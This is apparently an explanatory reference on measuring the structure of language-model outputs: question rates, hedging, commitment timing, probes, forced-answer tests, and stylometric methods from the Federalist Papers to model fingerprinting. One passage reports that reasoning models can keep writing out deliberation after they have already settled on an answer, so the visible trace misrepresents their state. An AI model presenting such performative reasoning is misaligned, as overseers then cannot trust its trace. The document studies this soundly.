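# Measuring the Shape of Language Model Outputs: Questions, Options and the Timing of Commitment

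## What the shape of a text is and what it might reveal

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers measure the text these models write to compare models, catch errors, and learn something about a model's state while it wrote. A volume measure counts how much text there is, in words, steps or tokens (the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes). A sentiment measure scores how positive, negative or emotional the text sounds. A shape feature describes how the text is organised: how often questions appear, how many alternatives are kept open, where one is chosen, and how often earlier points are checked. Researchers try to define shape features that do not depend on the text's length or topic, but they do not always succeed.

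Volume and sentiment are fairly easy to measure. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), a study of AI agents giving reasons for or against a recall in Taiwan, measures length with a standard token-counting program and sentiment with a second model, which is instructed to rate the tone of each reason from −1 to 1 and ignore which side the reason supports. Shape is harder to measure because someone has to decide what counts as a question or an option.

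Suppose a person asks how to store two thousand digital photographs. One reply might be, "You could keep them on an external drive, upload them to a cloud service, or print the best ones as an album. Each would work well for a collection this size. Do you mostly want to share the pictures or to protect them?" Another might be, "Upload them to a cloud service. It works well for a collection this size, keeps a copy safe if your computer fails, and lets relatives see the pictures from anywhere. Start with the oldest folder, since those files are the hardest to replace."

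| | Open reply | Settled reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 43 | 43 |
| Sentences | 3 | 3 |
| Tone | mildly positive | mildly positive |
| Sentences that ask something | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Options still standing at the end | 3 | 1 |
| Sentence that states the choice | none | the first |

The two replies are nearly the same in volume and sentiment, and differ only in the lower half of the table. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about emotional support. A measured therapeutic reply and one that validates the user immediately can both score as positive, although they differ in how early the validation comes and how much of the reply it takes up.

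It is harder to say what the difference reveals about the model. The model behind the open reply may not have favoured any of the three options, or it may have favoured one all along and ended on a question because of its training.

### States and traits

One of those explanations involves a model state, a temporary condition during a run, such as uncertainty or a settled preference for one answer, that affects what the model does next. The other involves a model trait, which is a lasting habit. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines traits as tendencies that recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another.

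Psychologists have long had to separate the two in people. Drawing on that work, Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write behaviour as a sum:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here τ is the individual's stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. Harry and Feng cite an analysis of Reddit posts in which about 72 to 74% of the variance, including measurement noise, was within persons, so differences between people's stable levels accounted for just over a quarter.

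When the sum is applied to question rate, the share of sentences that are questions, τ is the model's usual rate, s(X) is what this particular request adds, and ε includes chance, since a model normally picks its words partly at random. One reply gives only one value of Y, which isn't enough to separate the terms. Many replies across many tasks reveal τ. A within-question comparison, which compares several replies to the same request, is more useful for studying the state. The model and the request are constant, so any differences between the replies must have arisen during the runs. Some of those differences will be due to chance, so attributing any of them to a state requires separate evidence.

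### Evidence for a state

A model writes one token at a time. At each position, it computes layers of numbers called activations, then a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a model to continue documents. Post-training then makes it an assistant or a "reasoner" that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens, so it has far more shape to measure than a three-sentence reply.

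Anyone who claims that a shape feature reveals a state needs independent evidence of that state. Otherwise the argument is circular, as when someone infers that a model was unsure because it asked a question, then cites that uncertainty to explain why it asked.

Activations are the most direct source. Researchers read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information in them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave two large reasoning models multiple-choice questions and used probes to predict, partway through each trace, which answer the model would eventually give. On questions that mostly needed recall, the probes could do this well before another model, reading only the text, could tell that the first had reached a conclusion. So a model can keep writing out its deliberation after it has settled on an answer. The weakness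 of probes is that they can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about probe findings in general in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A probe's success can also reflect simple word statistics. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses averaged word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every context, to reproduce the kind of decoding evidence offered for emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

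A forced-answer test cuts a reasoning trace short and makes the model answer at once. It needs no access to activations. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a version that repeats the test after every step of the trace. The researchers keep the first i steps, add the marker that closes the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete it. This gives a trajectory A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. A₀ alone can be informative. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its most common freely reasoned answer on 67% of test questions.

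Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid generating an answer. At each point in a response to a yes-or-no question they compute

δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

from the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers as continuations. A δ of 2 corresponds to about 88% for "yes". The trouble with all such tests is that the interruption puts the model in a position it would not have reached by itself, and the reading can depend on how the researcher words the answers.

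Researchers can also induce a state and see how the text changes. One method is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) steered eight open models towards or away from states they label happy, interested, focused and impulsive. A separate judge model then picked which of two replies better expressed the label, and was right 63 to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state. Inducing a state is the only one of these methods that shows the direction of causation. But the model may never enter an induced state unaided, and steering can fail to change behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues steered δ, they shifted the preference at that point without reliably changing the answer the model went on to write.

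Asking the model is easier but less reliable. Martorell and Bianchi had their models rate their own states from 0 to 9 during conversations and compared the ratings with probe readings. Asking for a rating shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far. Even where rating and probe were significantly related, a probe reading taken before the question explained on average only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, against 13.6% for one taken after it. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave a second model only the reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1-32B, and it could reconstruct much the same confidence scores that DeepSeek had reported. A self-report may therefore only summarize the alternatives already written down, which would make it a poor check on a shape feature, since that feature comes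 from the same trace.

That leaves correctness, which is the easiest to obtain because benchmarks come with an answer key. It is somewhat related to uncertainty. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that, over 12,032 questions, the entropy of DeepSeek-v3.2's output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, averaged 0.844 nats on correct answers and 1.567 on wrong ones. The answer the model chose had an average probability of 0.554 when right and 0.249 when wrong.

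These are averages, and the exceptions are the cases of most interest. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that on questions models got wrong however long they reasoned, more reasoning made them more confident. Zhang and colleagues give a cleaner example, using a model that got 84% of simple arithmetic comparisons right. In eight of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the model's preference had settled on that answer an average of about 19 tokens before the model wrote it. Correctness is only a proxy for the model's state, because a model can be settled on a wrong answer or guess correctly while unsure. A shape feature that predicts errors may also reflect only how hard the question was.

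### From sentences to numbers

Deriving a shape feature from a text takes four steps: splitting the text into units, labeling each unit, turning the labels into rates, and comparing the rates with a baseline. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a full procedure for analyzing emotionally supportive replies this way, but they have not yet run it.

Each reply is split into sentences, and a classifier labels each sentence as a validation (it affirms the user's feelings), a question or a redirection towards advice. To check these labels, a second model also labels at least a fifth of the replies. Boppana and colleagues split traces into paragraphs instead. The choice of unit matters because a paragraph with one question among six sentences counts very differently under the two schemes.

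The labels become numbers such as the ratio of validations to questions, (V + 1)/(Q + 1), and an onset score, which is the position of the first validation divided by the length of the reply. An onset score of 0 means the validation comes at the very beginning, and replies that never validate get a 1. Adding 1 to each count in the ratio prevents division by zero, but it also makes the ratio depend partly on length, so it doesn't measure shape alone. A reply with one validation and no questions scores 2, while a reply with ten validations and no questions scores 11, although both validate without asking anything.

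Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would collect human replies to the same prompts as a baseline. For the density of validating phrases, they would report the model's figure minus the human one. They concede that peer-support forums have strong norms of validation, which could hide a real difference. Comparisons between models use a statistical baseline instead. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, estimate how much each task contributes to a feature and subtract it.

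The number this chain produces still has to pass two tests from psychology. One is reliability, meaning that the measurement comes out the same when repeated. For AI models, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) says it has to be repeated with new random seeds, paraphrased prompts and different tools, and after time has passed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask for a correlation above 0.7 between two rounds of replies to the same prompts. For the labels, they want a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 against independent annotation, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

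A measure is valid if it measures what it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the classic criterion that measurements of the same underlying quantity should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with measurements of something else. If question rate is a sign of uncertainty, it should rise and fall with the uncertainty shown by probe readings or forced answers, and follow them more closely than it follows word count.

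A feature usually fails that test because of a confound, a third factor that affects both the feature and what it is supposed to reveal. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) report that words such as "equation" and "substitute" were associated with correct answers in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This was because both models did better at mathematics than at other subjects on one of the two benchmarks, which covers many subjects. A within-question comparison removes such confounds because the topic and difficulty are the same for every reply.

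Hedging words ("perhaps", "might", "it seems that") are a borderline case between shape and content. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues define the hedging rate as the share of sentences with at least one expression from a fixed list. It is calculated the same way as question rate, but the words on the list were chosen for their meaning. The list is also broad, including "should", "would", "rather" and "basically". The settled reply scores zero, while every sentence of the open reply about photographs counts as a hedge because it contains "could", "would" or "mostly", even though the reply expresses no doubt that all three options would work.

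*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which a judge model gives no credit for filler that doesn't limit certainty. The open reply would probably score low under that rule. Such measures pick up surface expressions and cannot show whether a model was well calibrated, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns in its codebook. Hedging also increases with difficulty. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found a median hedging rate of about 10% of sentences on a mathematics benchmark and about 20% on a much harder general one. It is safest to report hedging separately from question rate and option breadth, and to include the word list used to measure it.

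## Word-use and authorship methods, from human writers to models

Researchers counted words from fixed lists long before anyone applied a list of hedging words to a language model. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, uses such counts mainly to identify a text's author, while psycholinguists use them to study the writer's state of mind. Both fields have tested their methods on people, whose identity and mood researchers can check without relying on the text, so their results are a useful guide to what similar counts could reveal about a model.

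### Why common words identify authors

The words that best identify an author are often function words, the articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words that readers barely notice, such as "the", "of" and "by". Content words, such as "cat" or "legislature", carry most of the meaning. *Function Words in Authorship Attribution* (Kestemont, 2014) gives the usual reasons for using function words to identify authors. All authors who share a language and period have to use the same ones, so a researcher can compare any two of their texts. Function words make up less than 0.04% of the vocabulary but over half of daily speech, so even a fairly short text contains many of them. How often they appear depends little on topic. Writers also seem to choose them with little attention, which would make their habits stable and hard to imitate.

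The claim about attention has the weakest support. When people count the letter f in a short sentence, they tend to miss the ones in "of", and many readers overlook the doubled word in "Paris in the the spring". But as Kestemont points out, these are experiments on reading, and writers may be more aware of their function words than readers are.

Independence from topic is also only approximate. Pronouns vary with genre, narrative perspective and sometimes subject matter, so researchers often delete them before counting. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) does this and also drops any word missing from too many of the compared texts, since such a word probably belongs to a particular story.

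### The Federalist Papers

The best-known test of function words used a set of American political essays. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree on who wrote most of them, but 12 could be by either Hamilton or Madison.

Hamilton and Madison wrote in much the same ornate style. In 1941 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a colleague measured sentence length in the two men's undisputed essays and found averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Sentence length is closer to a shape feature than a word count is, but its average did not distinguish the two writers.

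Two decades later, Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, turned to single words, counting them in 48 papers known to be Hamilton's and 50 known to be Madison's, including some from outside the series. Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. The rate of "war" did not distinguish them, because it varied with the subject, from zero to more than 14 per 1,000 words in both men's papers.

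They used Bayes' theorem to turn such counts into odds. Suppose Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times, and a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. The expected counts are 0.5 for Hamilton and 1 for Madison. If occurrences are independent and rare, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing x of them when the expected count is λ:

P(x) = e^(−λ) λˣ / x!

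For x = 4 this is 0.00158 under Hamilton's rate and 0.0153 under Madison's, so the count favors Madison by about 10 to 1. Someone who began at even odds should now think Madison about ten times as likely as Hamilton, but someone who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favor him by about 100 to 1. If the words are independent, the ratios for different words multiply, so many words that are each weak evidence can together provide strong evidence.

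Mosteller and Wallace narrowed 165 candidate words to 30, and the result favored Madison for all 12 papers. After they adjusted for several approximations, the odds were 80 to 1 for the weakest case, No. 55, and 800 to 1 for the next weakest, No. 56. The evidence for the other ten was stronger. They did not take the largest odds at face value, since the calculation leaves out possibilities such as Madison heavily rewriting Hamilton's drafts. They were surprised that eight common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together contributed more to the result than either "upon" or the rarer words that looked typical of one man.

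One of their technical findings, which applies to any count taken from a text, is that writers use words in bursts. Once a word has appeared in a paper, it may appear several more times. In one of Madison's known papers, the word "according" alone gave odds of over 13,000 to 1 for Madison under the Poisson distribution, which assumes a constant rate. Under the negative binomial, which lets an author's rate vary from paper to paper, it gave about 12 to 1. Questions in a model's replies may well come in bursts too, in which case five in one reply are much weaker evidence of a habit than five in separate replies.

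Another problem is that the best few words picked from a large pool will include some that only looked good by luck. In a simpler companion analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted 20 words using half of the papers of known authorship. The two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart in that half, but 4.5 apart in the other. Words they had classed in advance as more likely to depend on topic lost most of their power to separate the authors, while "upon" lost none. A researcher who tries forty shape features on one batch of replies and keeps the best five should expect a similar drop on the next batch.

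They also acknowledged that turning counts into rates does not fully correct for length. A word's absence from a 3,000-word paper is better evidence of the author's habits than its absence from a 1,000-word one, though both rates are zero. By the same reasoning, a question rate of zero in a three-sentence reply is very weak evidence of the model's usual rate.

### Burrows's Delta

Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002, is a much simpler method and works with any number of candidate authors. It starts from the most frequent words in a collection of texts. For each word i, the researcher calculates its frequency fᵢ in a text, then standardizes it with the word's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ across the collection:

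zᵢ(D) = (fᵢ(D) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the standardized frequencies of the disputed text D and those of a candidate author A, over n words:

Δ(D, A) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(D) − zᵢ(A)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. The invented example below uses three words and two candidates, with frequencies given per 1,000 words.

| Word | Mean in collection | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
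|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 | 63 | 55 |
| and | 30 | 5 | 28 | 29 | 31 |
| upon | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

For "the", the disputed text has a z of 0.5, Author A has 0.3 and Author B has −0.5. The difference is therefore 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B. "And" gives differences of 0.2 and 0.6, and "upon" gives 2.8 and 0.2. The results are:

Δ(D, A) = (0.2 + 0.2 + 2.8) / 3 = 1.07

Δ(D, B) = (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.60

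Delta picks Author B. Without standardization, the average differences would be 1.93 for A and 4.40 for B, making A the closer match, because a gap of 10 in "the" would outweigh a gap of 2.8 in "upon". *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2015) reports the same problem in real novels. With unstandardized frequencies, words outside the hundred most common had almost no effect on the result.

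In the example, "upon" accounts for nearly all of Author A's distance, but one unusual word should not decide a real case. Researchers therefore commonly base the distance on 50 to 500 words, according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) breaks the total down word by word to show which words an attribution depends on.

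The method works well with enough words. Evert and colleagues tested it on collections of English, French and German novels, each with 25 authors and three novels per author. The best version, Cosine Delta, measures the angle between two texts' lists of z-scores. It grouped most of the novels correctly by author.

Some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, therefore set a confidence threshold below which the author counts as unknown. They also conclude that all the texts should be of one well-defined type, so a researcher shouldn't compare an author's letters with a rival's novels. Delta does less well in Latin and Polish, where word endings express much of the grammar that English expresses with function words. Even in English it can be inconclusive. J. K. Rowling is known to have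 written the Robert Galbraith detective novels, but in *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same* (2024) only some forms of Delta gave a clear answer.

### Word counts and mental states

Psychologists use many of the same words for a different purpose. Their standard tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program whose dictionary sorts words into categories such as pronouns, anxiety and cognitive processes. It looks up each word of a text and reports the percentage of words in each category. In "I worry that I hurt her", two of the six words are first-person singular pronouns, so that category scores 33%. "Worry" counts towards both anxiety and affect, the broader category that contains it.

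Many LIWC categories measure what a text is about or how emotional it sounds. The pronoun categories are closer to stylometry. The most studied claim about them is that depressed people say "I", "me" and "my" more often because they focus on themselves.

The link between depression and the use of first-person singular pronouns is real but small. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from a total of 3,758 people and found r = 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.16. This correlation accounts for under 2% of the variance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a person who uses these pronouns more than the median has about a 54% chance of also being above the median for depression, compared with 50% by chance.

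Frequent use of first-person singular pronouns may not be a sign of depression in particular. Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language*, conclude that it marks a general proneness to distress. Their evidence is fairly strong, since they pooled 4,754 participants from six laboratories and registered the analysis in advance. This proneness is closer to a trait than to a state.

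The link also depends on the task. *Me, myself, and I* asked people to recall good and bad memories. Among people who were not depressed, pronoun use during bad memories correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.58, but the correlation during good memories was 0.24 and not statistically significant. Among patients with major depression, for whom a marker would matter most, the correlation was −0.03 even for bad memories. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a marker that appears only when people recall bad memories is hard to use on ordinary text.

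The use of first-person singular pronouns as a sign of depression also doesn't carry over easily to other languages. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* reports that these pronouns contributed little to its predictions. One likely reason is that Chinese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so a pronoun count misses many of their references to themselves.

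Simpler measures can also pick up depression. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared depressed and healthy speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia, and found that the depressed speakers used fewer words overall and more negative words. A researcher would have to account for both differences before showing that pronouns add information.

Word counts have not been much better at detecting lying, which is a more temporary state than depression. Human judges detect lies only slightly better than chance, so even a modest cue would help. In *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues (2015) reviewed 44 studies that used software to look for such cues, covering 79 cues in all. They found a small overall effect that varied with the kind of event, the liar's motivation and how interactive the conversation was. As the researchers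 had expected, liars showed more signs of mental effort than truth-tellers and expressed more negative emotion. But liars did not express more uncertainty, so counting hedges may not be a good way to detect deception in a model.

The depression and authorship results can be put on roughly the same scale. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to averages about 0.26 standard deviations apart. In the half of the papers that Mosteller and Wallace kept back for testing, "upon" alone separated Hamilton from Madison by 3.8 standard deviations, more than ten times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because "upon" was the best of thousands of words and each paper was long, but no plausible correction would make the two results similar.

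### The same methods on models

Since function words can separate two statesmen with the same prose style, they might also separate a model from people. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, tested this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They took 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries written by people, and had the model write essays and entries on the same topics, using two prompts. They measured the rates of the 27 most common function words, then used principal component analysis to find the few dimensions, each a weighted sum of these rates, along which the texts differed most.

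The first dimension separated most human texts from most of the model's. The model used fewer function words overall but more of "and", partly because it wrote phrases packed with nouns and adjectives and joined them together. People also changed their style more between essays and encyclopedia entries than the model did. The model's essays and entries did not differ significantly on the first dimension with one prompt, but they differed clearly with the other, though less than the human ones did. So at least part of what looked like a fixed habit of the model depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

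A third of the 27 words are pronouns or auxiliary verbs, such as "they", "is" and "can". Mosteller and Wallace called these two classes "dangerously contextual". Three such words, "they", "is" and "be", are among the six that most strongly marked the human end of the first dimension. Matching the topics reduces this risk but does not remove it, because two essays on the same topic can still differ in how much they discuss people.

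Models are easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same requests to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

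They then damaged the texts in stages to find out what the classifier was relying on.

| Version of the responses | Accuracy on the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also put in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters put in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the fingerprint is therefore in which words a model uses. Shuffling the words destroys any record of when a response settles on an option or goes back to check an earlier point, yet it lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about six percentage points beyond the drop from losing punctuation. A classifier can thus recognize a model almost perfectly while ignoring most of the features this reference covers. Those features may still be informative, but success at identifying models isn't evidence that they are.

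The fingerprint also persists when length and layout are restricted. On a second set of four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when Sun and colleagues asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Post-training changes the fingerprint enough for the classifier to distinguish a Qwen2.5 model before post-training from the same model afterwards with 96.8% accuracy. The classifier was less accurate at telling apart four sizes of post-trained Qwen2.5 model, at 59.8% against 25% for guessing. Related models' writing habits probably overlap, since their developers tend to use similar data and training methods.

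Language models can also serve as the measuring instrument. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They then measured each model's loss on books it had not seen. Loss is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. In all ten repetitions, every book had the lowest loss under the model trained on its own author.

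The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the text hidden. When they replaced every function word with a marker, leaving only content words, the models reliably learned to distinguish 6 of the 8 authors. The models distinguished 5 with only function words left, and 3 with only parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind is better. Function words alone were not enough to distinguish every author, even with whole books to learn from.

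The poor result for parts of speech matters here because a sequence of part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, is the version of a text closest to pure arrangement. But the method may understate how much these labels reveal about authorship. Stropkay and colleagues describe training each model until its loss fell to a fixed level. A text made of a few dozen labels is much easier to predict than one with a full vocabulary, so a model can reach that level after learning little more than how common each label is.

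These methods identify writers well but detect a writer's state poorly, largely because of how they work. In Harry and Feng's sum, an authorship method estimates τ, the writer's stable level. Long texts help because the situation and noise terms partly cancel out, and researchers discard words whose rates move too much with the situation. A stylometrist would discard a word that a writer used only when unsure, for much the same reason as "war". Someone studying a model's state wants such words and has to look for them in texts by a single model. In one comparison of that kind, Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish responses that the same model wrote under different sampling settings, which control how it picks its next words. Their classifier did only slightly better than guessing.

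## How often a model asks questions

A question from a model is not always a sign of uncertainty, because models also ask questions for other reasons. Two researchers can also get very different question rates from the same text if they count differently.

### What counts as a question

A clarifying question asks the user for something the task needs, such as which of two files to edit. A self-question is one the model asks in its reasoning trace and then tries to answer ("Does this still hold for negative numbers?"). A rhetorical question makes a point and needs no answer. A closing offer proposes more help at the end of a reply. A model could ask a clarifying question or a self-question because it lacks knowledge, but that is an unlikely reason for a rhetorical question or a closing offer.

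The simplest method is to count question marks. It misses "Please tell me which file you mean", and it counts a question that the model is only quoting from the user's email. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, use this method as part of a detector for wrong answers. They sample ten reasoning traces per problem, split each into steps, usually at paragraph breaks, and compute

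question rate = (1/K) Σₖ (1/Tₖ) Σᵢ qᵢₖ

where K is the number of traces, Tₖ is the number of steps in trace k, and qᵢₖ is the number of question marks in step i of that trace. A step with three question marks adds three, so the result is an average per step and can exceed 1.

The detector treats a high rate of question marks as a sign of error, but Zollicoffer and colleagues warn that self-questioning may signal confusion in a terse trace and careful exposition in a long paragraph. Their formula therefore gives question marks almost no weight when steps average 28 words and nearly full weight when they average 8. Oddly, it also gives them nearly full weight when steps average 48 words. They report results only for groups of features, so it is unclear how much question marks contribute on their own.

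Rhetorical questions are hard to filter out because a question mark is a poor guide to a question's purpose. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, used two collections of social media questions that earlier researchers had labeled. In these collections, 2,332 of the 4,997 questions from Twitter were rhetorical, as were 609 of the 971 from Reddit. Models may ask far fewer rhetorical questions than people arguing online.

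Yao and colleagues also trained probes to detect rhetorical questions from two language models' activations. A probe trained on one collection worked fairly well on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random rhetorical question above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yet probes trained on different collections ranked different questions as the most rhetorical, with an overlap often below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some responded to the stance of a whole argument and others to the wording of one sentence. A filter built on one kind of text may therefore remove a different sort of question when used on another kind.

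### One transcript, several rates

In this invented session, a user asks a model to plan a July dinner for twelve. The user mentions a nut allergy after the first reply and accepts a shopping list after the second. The table lists every sentence the model wrote.

| Place | Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | For twelve guests, one large dish is easiest. | – |
| Reasoning | Is a stew too heavy for July? | self-question |
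| Reasoning | Probably, so a cold buffet is safer. | – |
| Reply 1 | A cold buffet would suit a summer evening. | – |
| Reply 1 | Please tell me about any allergies. | clarifying question |
| Reply 2 | In that case, leave out the pesto. | – |
| Reply 2 | Who wants to spend a party in the kitchen? | rhetorical question |
| Reply 2 | Prepare everything the day before. | – |
| Reply 2 | Would you like a shopping list? | closing offer |
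| Reply 3 | The list below covers all twelve guests. | – |
| Reply 3 | If you want, I can also sort it by shop. | closing offer |

The rate depends on what the researcher counts and what they divide by. A turn here is one reply and any reasoning before it.

| Rule | Share of sentences | Share of turns | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question marks, including reasoning | 3 of 11 (27%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 1 |
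| Question marks, replies only | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 1 |
| Clarifying questions only | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 1 |
| Clarifying questions and closing offers | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 1 |

The replies contain two question marks, one in a rhetorical question and one in an offer. The only request that affects the plan has no question mark. Counting the tasks that contain a question hides these differences, because a task counts if it has a single question anywhere. Longer sessions are also more likely to count, because they have more room for a question.

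*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, avoids some of these problems by reporting several figures: the share of runs with at least one question, the average number of questions per run, and the improvement in performance per question. Ten runs with one question each have the same average as one run with ten questions and nine with none, but the share is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. The benchmark's agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, ask questions through a special tool, so the researchers can count the questions without interpreting any sentences.

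### Labeling what a question does

For ordinary conversation, researchers use dialogue-act labeling, which labels each message by what it does. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) label three "grounding acts", which speakers use to make sure they understand each other: clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see". Two of the researchers labeled a fifth of the conversations by hand, choosing one main act per message. They used half of these to write labeling instructions for GPT-4 and the other half to test its labels.

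Their definition of clarification covers only questions about what the other person meant. A question that seeks new information is a follow-up. One way to tell them apart is to put "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K. Do you mean the Python file?" sounds awkward, so it is probably a clarification. "O.K. Are you happy about the new job?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. By this test, the request about allergies is a follow-up, and the dinner transcript contains no clarification. Studies of agents usually call both kinds clarification, so their rates can't be compared with these.

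GPT-4 had difficulty with the distinction until it was given examples. Its F1 score for clarifications, which combines the share of clarifications it found with the share of its clarification labels that were right, then rose from 0.40 to 0.85 out of 1. Human annotators also struggled. In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) report that much of their annotators' early disagreement was over clarifications and follow-ups. The kappas for agreement in the two studies, 0.72 and 0.71, were calculated after the annotators had discussed their differences, so these figures probably overstate how well two people working separately would agree.

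### Models compared with people

The 2023 study took 100 human conversations in each of three settings. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write its own next message. Across the three settings, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. The rates for the two kinds of question were as follows.

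| Setting | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 | Clarifications, people | Clarifications, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Teaching | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

In teaching, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, but mostly at different points, with a kappa of only 0.17. Similar rates therefore don't show that the model asks when a teacher would. There is also no single right place to ask, since people disagree with each other too. When people wrote the supporter's messages for the same emotional support conversations, their kappa with the original supporters was only 0.36 for follow-ups.

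Post-training seems to have made models ask questions less often. Shaikh and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B first on example conversations and then by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to give answers that raters preferred. The first stage had no clear effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched people's, but the match worsened as the second stage went on. The model wrote follow-ups in 20.0% of its messages after the first stage and in 16.0% after the second. In another family of models, trained on human feedback, DPO reduced the average rate of grounding acts by 12.1%.

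The preference data may explain this. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the Mistral experiment, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The researchers searched for any question, so these figures combine all four kinds. Still, a rater who sees only one reply has little reason to reward a question that would only help a turn later.

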